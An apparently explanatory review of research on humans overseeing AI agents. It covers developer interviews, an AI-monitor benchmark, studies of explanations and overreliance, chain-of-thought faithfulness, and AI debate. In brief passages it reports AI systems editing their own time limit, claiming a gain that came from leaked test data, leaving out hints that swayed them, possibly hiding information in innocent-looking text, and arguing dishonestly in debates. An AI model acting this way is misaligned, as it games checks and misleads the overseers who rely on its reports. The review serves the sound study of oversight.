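Software developers supervise agents every day, and the code they are responsible for is often too long to read in full. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The findings are based on developers' own accounts of what they do, so they don't measure how many errors developers catch.

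The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small jobs finish quickly. One developer had found that correcting an agent that had gone off course didn't help, so it was better to stop it and start again with a new prompt. Reviewing the finished code took the most attention, and they had to review it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else as well.

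Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use to get through these reviews:

- They check the plan and assume that the agent followed it.
- They treat code that passes its tests as correct.
- They skim the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of the changes for anything odd.
- They trust the agent when the subject is new to them.

The first of these has the same weakness as the flowchart. Relying on tests is sounder if the tests are good, but in the experiment by Wen and colleagues they often were not. Skimming explanations is risky because the agent wrote them. One developer asked the agent for a diagram of its changes, which is convenient for large updates but depends on the agent describing them correctly.

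Because developers trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, they check its work least on the subjects they know least about. One developer released a feature written in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted that they weren't qualified to judge Go code. Another developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if the answers were similar. Agreement is some evidence of correctness, but it is weaker evidence if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes.

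Developers were more careful when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on the developer's explanation of how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes built only for demonstrations. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on how often it misses a serious error, which the study did not measure. The developers mostly gave agents small jobs, so their habits may work less well for the longer jobs that agents now take on.

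### What an overseer needs besides the trace

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team is a useful comparison because examining agents' work is its job. Passi also co-wrote the study of developers, so the two works are not fully independent.

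The team's biologists and computer scientists ask an agent to do tasks such as running an analysis or drawing a graph. They set the conditions in advance and study the outputs, traces and logs afterward, rather than watching the agent continuously. Closer review showed that some tasks that appeared complete relied on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. So experts with time and a well-defined task can find such errors in the records, although the fieldwork doesn't establish how many they miss.

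The laboratory wants to know whether the agent got the right answer and whether its procedure was acceptable. Passi and Singh distinguish a scientific method, an agreed procedure that others can repeat and challenge, from an agent's "working", which it may improvise. Their example is The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reader who saw only the finished results would not know that the limit had changed.

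Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four requirements:

- **Knowledge:** the overseer understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see enough of its actions, and make sense of them.
- **Control:** she can shape and limit its behaviour.
- **Intervention:** she can act on a failure before it does serious harm.

Companies tend to let users intervene through pause buttons and approval requests, but a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh therefore want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for oversight. They also recommend adding friction at chosen points so that users can inspect or redirect the work.

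They define the first requirement mainly as knowing the system. The hospital manager might understand AI agents thoroughly and still not think to ask about deaths at home. Their recommendations partly address this gap. Like the AI Act, they call for overseers with the relevant expertise, training and authority, and they add that overseers need time. This recommendation would not help if the agent's work was beyond every available expert.

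### Can a monitor find what the agent left out?

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* uses AgentMonBench, an October 2026 benchmark, to test AI monitors on software engineering work. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples.

SpecGAP removes four or five important rules from a program's documentation but leaves the code alone. The monitor has to identify the rules that the code still follows but the documentation no longer mentions. In one illustration, the missing rule covers how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that could reverse the models' ranking.

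SilentSwap changes the code in five places but leaves the documentation unchanged. Each change makes the program behave differently from its description, but the program still passes all its existing tests, so a developer who relies on test results would miss the error. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning.

FeedbackTrace uses real conversations between people and coding agents in which the user eventually objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data the user wanted to keep. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection, and the monitor has to name the choice the user should have had the chance to confirm.

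Eight models tried each test both with the original files or trace and with a version in which a conventional program had grouped related pieces of evidence. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the range from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Test | What the monitor had to identify | Original material | Organized evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Rules missing from the documentation | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
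| SilentSwap | How the code's behaviour had changed | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| FeedbackTrace | The choice the user later objected to | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

Organizing the evidence usually helped monitors, but even the best one scored only about 0.5 on real conversations. Monitors did worse on longer traces. Averaged over three models, monitors reading the original traces found a relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of traces and 42% of the longest third.

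These scores may understate what AI monitors can do, because the researchers ran the models with extended reasoning switched off or set low. Two other AI models graded the answers in the table, and the average scores they gave on FeedbackTrace differed by about 0.1. FeedbackTrace also includes only choices that a user eventually noticed and objected to, so it doesn't measure how well monitors catch choices that users missed. Those choices are a greater concern when the agent knows more than its overseer.

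In FeedbackTrace, the monitor was told that every trace contained a choice worth reporting. In everyday use, a monitor would first have to decide whether there was anything to report. The researchers tested this separately, with 50 conversations that warranted a warning and 50 that did not. Using organized evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the conversations that warranted a warning, but also 84% of those that did not. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively.

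If 10 conversations in 100 contained a choice worth reporting, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts, about 5 of them justified, and miss the other 5 choices. Luna would find 9 of the 10 but raise about 85 alerts, so it would save its user little reading compared with checking every conversation. Which monitor is more useful depends on how serious a missed choice is and how quickly a person can dismiss a false alarm.

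The researchers examined the failures of three models. In every FeedbackTrace failure, the monitor had the relevant events in front of it but failed to pick out the right decision or to explain it fully, so finding the evidence was not the main difficulty. Human readers have a similar problem when they see an assumption in a trace but do not realize that it changes the answer.

The researchers also tried the approach on a working agent, OpenAI's Codex. They had it review the evidence at set points in five research tasks. In one task, Codex had to choose the best version of a program that sorts data into categories. Without the review, it chose a version that got 90 of 120 test cases right, compared with 86 for the original, and reported an improvement. With the review, it traced the extra training data and found that 8 of the 80 added examples were altered copies of test cases. It told the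 user and kept the original version.

Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it. But it ran each task only once with the review and once without, and the researchers had built the tasks around known failures. They also did not measure whether people judge an agent's work more accurately after reading a monitor's findings.

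## Which explanations help an overseer judge, and which only persuade?

An explanation helps an overseer judge an answer when it gives her something to check. One that only gives her reasons to agree can persuade her whether the answer is right or wrong. For example, when Codex reported that some of its training examples were altered copies of test cases, its user could compare the two side by side. If Codex had instead attributed the new version's higher score to more varied training data, the user would have had a reason to agree but nothing to check.

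Suppose the hospital manager asks her agent why readmissions fell. It replies that the new rule keeps unstable patients in hospital for longer, so the people who go home are less likely to come back. This may be true, but it would sound just as plausible if the rule were doing harm. She would be better served by a table showing how many patients came back, how many died at home and how many did neither, before and after the rule. The table would contain no argument, but she could check that the counts for each group added up to 1,000, and she could see the deaths. A list of the readmitted patients would be just as easy to check, but it would leave out the deaths.

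### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI answers that there is a way through a maze. Without more information, a person must either solve the maze herself or trust the answer. If the AI draws a path, she can confirm the answer in seconds by following it. She still has to solve the maze herself if the path runs into a wall, because a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.

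The same kind of explanation can be conclusive for one question and useless for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is favourable and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Many explanation tools also mark the words or factors that weighed most in the AI's prediction. Engineers can use them to find faults in a model, but the grounds they show for a wrong answer often look credible.

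Another version of the maze, closer to the hospital's report, has three exits, and the AI is asked which is nearest. It names one and draws a path to it. A person can confirm that the path is open, but to know that the exit is the nearest, she would have to compare the path with the shortest paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing people only one path would not help them much and that showing all three would, but they did not test this. The hospital's agent likewise documented one outcome and left out the one the manager needed for comparison.

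As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether teams of people and an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five teams did better than either alone. In the other 24, it did not, and 21 of those teams failed to do better. The remaining three might have succeeded without the explanation, since people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. This evidence may be weaker than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification.

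Fok and Weld's account also implies two limits for an overseer who lacks expertise. She can check an answer only if she knows what would make it wrong, and in a specialist field she may not know. Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't give her the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images correctly 80% and 50% of the time. They get help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery's accuracy rises to 82%, which is the AI's 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%. Blake's rises only to 55%, because Blake still misclassifies half of the images the AI got wrong.

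Fok and Weld also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which treats accepting any wrong answer as a mistake. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, she is sensible to accept an answer she can't judge, even if it turns out to be wrong. They would instead ask whether she relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. For someone supervising a much more capable agent, however, meeting that standard means approving everything she can't check, which may be the most accurate policy available but isn't oversight.

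### Explanations and agreement

In most early experiments on explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. People did better with its help, but would have done better still by accepting everything it said. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

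On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the book reviews or logic questions either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This pattern didn't appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

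The researchers tried two ways of improving the explanations, but neither significantly improved people's overall accuracy. In the first, one of the researchers picked out convincing phrases by hand. In the second, people saw the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. They then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but when they doubted it, they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

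*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found much the same in a wider survey, which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People with an AI's help did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Who was better at the task to begin with mattered far more. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

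Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, an overseer who lacks expertise will get fewer answers right herself and will also be worse at choosing between her answer and the AI's.

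Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers on generative AI and relies on AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Human-AI combinations again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's solo performance. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is limited evidence that explanations help people judge, because if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, even an explanation that only persuades. The researchers also describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

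People may need to learn how to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answers as they went along. When people got explanations without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback could teach people what the AI's explanations look like when the AI is wrong.

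None of those studies deliberately gave feedback to only some participants, so something else about them may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, whether or not they had explanations. Many overseers get no such feedback.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

An overseer who can't check everything could concentrate on the cases where the AI is least sure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this approach at Google DeepMind, along with what to show people when they check those cases. The task was to decide whether individual sentences from the answers of Google's chatbot were accurate. Trained fact-checkers provided reference verdicts for 1,918 sentences. The researchers built an AI rater that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned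 about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it repeatedly and measured its confidence as the share of runs that reached the same verdict.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix lists 84.7% for the majority, still below the AI.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%.

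Sending those 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either achieved alone. The gain over the AI's 87.7% was modest because people handled less than 15% of the 1,918 sentences. They were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those, so they got about 30 more sentences right than it would have, which raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points.

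This method can't correct errors that the AI makes confidently. Based on the published percentages, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125 or so were in sentences that no person would see. The method also works only if the confidence score falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, and if people still judge some cases better than the AI does. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

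### Evidence without a verdict

Next, the researchers compared ten ways of working on the doubtful sentences, with about 72 people in each group. One group had no help. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. Another group saw only search results, and another saw search results and the quotations the AI had selected. The last group read two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts.

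Search results with quotations were the only form of help that made people significantly more accurate than they were without help. The table compares them with a fuller version that added the AI's reasoning and verdict. The paper doesn't report the table's last figure, but it can be calculated from the others.

| Help with the 280 doubtful sentences | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
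|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than people with no help, and somewhat worse than chance. The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

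The likely reason is that readers can check a quotation. Software had confirmed that each one appeared word for word in the search results, and readers could see for themselves whether it supported the sentence. An AI can also select useful quotations but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and people who see only the quotations can still reach the right conclusion. People shown the AI's verdict and reasoning tended to follow the AI, which was wrong on about 40% of these sentences.

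People who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong, even though the confidence score was low for all of these sentences. Several warnings that the material could be misleading did not prevent this. A bonus that doubled the hourly pay of accurate raters also did not reduce overreliance on the verdict and reasoning. Showing people the opposing write-ups avoided overreliance, but that group had the lowest accuracy, at 64.9%.

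Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who had the quotations, and took a majority vote. This raised accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences to 84.5%, and accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. About three quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences that only the AI had judged.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the value of the quotations. The researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A later round, with more experienced raters, is a fairer comparison. Individuals with no help got 82.7% of the full set right, up from 75.1% in the first round. When the AI again handled the cases it was confident about and people handled the doubtful ones, total accuracy was 90.3% if people had no help and 90.5% if they had quotations.

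Practice had removed most of the benefit of the quotations, but it did not stop the AI's verdicts from misleading people. Experienced raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, got 70.0% of the doubtful sentences right, against 74.1% for those without help. The better people's own answers are, the more harm an aid does by moving them towards the AI's answer.

These people were not working far beyond their expertise, since they could look up most of what they needed. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old. People may judge few cases better than a stronger AI does, and evidence may be less useful to people who can't interpret it. The hospital manager might read a quotation from a statistics textbook about competing risks without realizing that it applied to her report.

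### Overseers who expect the agent to be right

An overseer who knows that her agent has a good record is especially prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Many earlier experiments could not detect this, because their AI argued for the wrong answer half the time and so had no good record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

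In the first of two studies, 192 people answered specialist questions with two possible answers each. They could discuss the questions with GPT-4, which got 75% of them right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

When a model is usually right, it is hard for an overseer to do better than accepting every answer. If the model is right on 75% of two-answer questions, the odds that it is wrong are one to three, so the overseer should switch to the other answer only on evidence that is more than three times as likely to appear when the model is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, the evidence has to be more than nineteen times as likely. A source that flatly contradicts the answer might be strong enough, but a feeling that the argument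 is a little weak would fall far short. If a second opinion is available, the overseer can ask for one on weaker evidence, because a needless second opinion does less harm than a wrong answer.

In the second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online. Some also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims, but the guidance again brought no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

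This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, in which search results and quotations made people more accurate. One possible reason is that the people who benefited in that study had not seen a verdict, while the participants in Recchia's study had already read the model's answer and may have looked for support for it. Another is that single sentences are easier to check than long answers. Neither study separates these two possibilities.

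Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, one of Fok and Weld's five successes. On the MMLU exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because they talked longer about harder questions, but the result still casts doubt on the idea that cross-examination made them accurate. They may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the assistant otherwise. That works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't, so the advantage shrinks as models improve.

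Asking the overseer for her judgement before showing her the AI's answer can limit the answer's influence on her. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced overreliance. Fok and Weld point out that such tactics take time and effort and can make people less satisfied with the system. They are also harder to use when the task is beyond the overseer's expertise, because her first judgement may be little more than a guess.

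Although the manager couldn't have estimated the discharge rule's effect in advance, she could have listed what would count as failure, such as patients returning to the hospital or dying at home, before opening the report, and then looked for each item. The experiments did not test this kind of list, but it would have led her to notice that the report left out deaths.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

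A faithful explanation reports what produced the answer. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than being able to verify the answer. A mathematician may guess a result and find a proof later. The proof doesn't describe how she arrived at the result, but a reader can still use it to check the result. Faithfulness becomes important when the overseer can't check the answer and has to judge it by the reasoning, or wants to predict what the agent will do next time.

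Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers often test its faithfulness by planting a hint. For example, they might add a remark that a professor favours option C, a wrong answer. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor's opinion.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed one of 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of cases, but someone who also read the chain of thought would have found an acknowledgement in almost nine out of ten. Earlier results were worse for some models. A 2025 Anthropic study cited in the paper,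 which covered models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found faithfulness as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In *Lie to Me* (2026), an AI judge rated 69.7% of responses as faithful, while a second automated method, based partly on keywords, gave 82.6%. The gap was largest, at 43 points, for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to please the user. The study also found that models in every family it tested were less open about hints involving social pressure than about those involving rule-breaking. This is a problem for oversight because an overseer who mentions the result she hopes for is applying social pressure.

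Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper's own method also found chains of thought that left out important parts of the model's decision. Such a chain could mislead an overseer even if every sentence in it were true, just as a report whose figures were all correct misled the manager.

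*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes several ways a chain of thought can differ from the model's real reasoning. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. Writing the chain of thought may help it reach an answer even though the text doesn't record how it did so. The model could also hide information in innocent-looking text.

The same paper, from November 2026, found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure and present them differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports. A hospital choosing between agents would struggle to compare their faithfulness. A common test seems feasible, since an outside team has already evaluated 18 frontier models.

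Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that existing explanation techniques, developed mainly for static models, have limits when applied to agents that plan and act over many steps. An early mistake can affect everything that follows, and an explanation of the final step may not include it.

But agents also leave a log of what they did, which an overseer can use to check some of their stated reasons. Suppose the hospital's agent says it left out deaths at home because the civil register was incomplete. The manager can't tell whether that was the real reason, and she may not know how complete a register needs to be. But she can check the log to see whether the agent ever opened the register. If it didn't, she has good reason to doubt the explanation, even if she knows no statistics.

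## Can a second AI help a non-expert decide who is right?

The hospital manager would search the log for the civil death register only if she knew that the register mattered. A second AI could tell her by pointing out that the agent's report counts readmissions but not deaths at home, and that the agent never opened the register. She could confirm both points herself.

In critique, one AI produces an answer, another looks for faults in it, and a person decides whether the faults are real. OpenAI's CriticGPT, introduced in 2024, writes critiques of computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites the CriticGPT work and an earlier study as evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws in code and summaries. It adds that critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. The earlier study also found that larger models are better critics,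 but that their own work is harder to criticize.

False criticisms are a particular problem for a non-expert. Suppose a critic told the manager that her figures were worthless because the agent had ignored differences between wards. Statisticians do worry about such differences, so she couldn't dismiss the complaint, but she couldn't evaluate it either. If she asked the agent to respond and then the critic to reply, she would be judging a debate.

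### Why a false answer might lose a debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train and supervise AI. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can attack the weakest part of a false answer, and the AI defending that answer then needs to make more false claims.

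A debate about the discharge rule might go like this:

1. One AI claims that patients fared better under the new rule, because fewer came back and nothing else got worse.
2. Its opponent accepts that fewer came back but disputes that nothing else got worse.
3. The first AI now has to defend that claim, so it says that deaths at home did not rise.
4. The opponent produces the register, which shows 20 deaths before the rule and 60 after it.

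The manager only has to compare two numbers. Debate could save much more work in a larger argument. If every claim rests on five smaller ones and the argument is ten levels deep, it ends in nearly ten million basic claims. The debate follows a single path down to one of them, so the judge has to check only that one. If the main claim is false, at least one of the five claims supporting it must be false too. A good opponent picks a false claim at every level until it reaches one simple enough for the judge to check. An honest debater's claims are all true, so no path leads to a false one.

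Irving and colleagues also proved a mathematical version of this argument (recounted in Guan and Hou, 2026, *When Debate Fails*). If both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time. Perfect play is demanding because the opponent must know at every level which claim is false.

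### Arguments too long for anyone to check

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater could exploit this condition by hiding the flaw in a part of its argument that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

Suppose a dishonest AI makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither AI can tell which. An opponent that attacks a step at random will pick a sound one 999 times out of 1,000, and the dishonest AI will then win. The judge could accept "there is a mistake somewhere" as an objection, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

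In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different procedure, prover-estimator debate, to deal with it. As Guan and Hou describe it, a prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then chooses the one on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken and splits that one too. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a trusted check. The prover is rewarded for exposing bad estimates and the estimator for making good ones.

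The estimator can therefore give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right without having to find the flaw. The prover can't find the flaw either, so it gains almost nothing whichever step it picks.

The theory also needs a rule against arguments as fragile as this one. If the steps are independent and each is 99.9% certain, all 1,000 hold only 37% of the time. At 99.99% certainty, they all hold 90% of the time. A difference in the estimates too small for anyone to settle would reverse the verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. An honest prover has to find a more stable argument, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, and some true claims may not have one.

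Under these assumptions, honest provers gain on average and dishonest ones lose. Guan and Hou tested whether AI models would learn to play honestly. They trained two copies of a small language model as prover and estimator on QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching trial. The models failed to learn honest play, and either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. They had only one billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence of what current systems could learn. But Guan and Hou doubt that size alone explains the failure. They think a game can reward honesty in theory even if ordinary training methods never find the honest strategy.

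### What the early experiments tested

Most early experiments with people also used QuALITY. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the usual design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that has a 50% chance of being wrong. Consultancy stands in for training on human approval, where a person sees only the AI's case for its own answer.

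*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three earlier studies of debate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges under the same conditions. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that year that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

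Debate therefore helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Part of the benefit may have come from the debaters picking out useful passages, much as quotations without a verdict helped the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind. This would help the hospital manager, whose main problem was that nobody had told her about the deaths. It would be less useful to someone who had all the facts but couldn't follow the reasoning.

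### Debate when people start out wrong

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements on topics that few people know well, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

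Participants first chose between two general beliefs, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants held the false belief, which made the false statement about flights more attractive. Participants then chose one of the two specific statements and rated their confidence. Next they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Participants in the consultancy group instead questioned one copy of Claude, which argued for an assigned statement. Nobody was allowed to look anything up.

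| Procedure | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |
| Debate, weighted vote | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58 → 68 |

The gain from debate on the same question was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Its final score of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, so the trial does not firmly establish that one person who has read a debate does better than chance. People who began with the false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, but they still chose the wrong statement more often than the right one.

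Which people changed their answers is better evidence for debate. After reading a debate, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. If the debate had merely confused people, both groups would have switched equally often. In consultancy, 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer abandoned it. People were about as likely to follow the consultant to a wrong answer as to the right one, and their confidence rose more than in any other group.

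The related questions tested whether a debate corrects the underlying belief. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, so this is not evidence of an improvement. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because scores were almost the same after the two kinds of debate. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so a large loss is still possible.

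Weighted voting, in which more confident people's votes count for more, gave the best result. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from answers they already had, rather than running a separate experiment. A simple majority vote did nearly as well, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the question for a few minutes after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

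People who were more confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. An organisation could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else, though only 28% of verdicts met that threshold.

Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, most of which gained little or nothing. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain the drop. These models could already answer most of the questions, so the debaters could give them fewer new facts than they could give people.

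The statements in this trial were short, and no outside expert had verified them. The researchers acknowledge that the difficulty came from unfamiliar content rather than long chains of reasoning. The trial therefore doesn't test debates that depend on a 1,000-step argument.

### An adviser who is usually right

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject where people had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half sceptical of it. The participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and could question the AIs, which were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

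Average accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions. Debate had a clear advantage among people who accepted the consensus, who finished at 71% with debate and 56% with consultancy. Sceptics finished at 69% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

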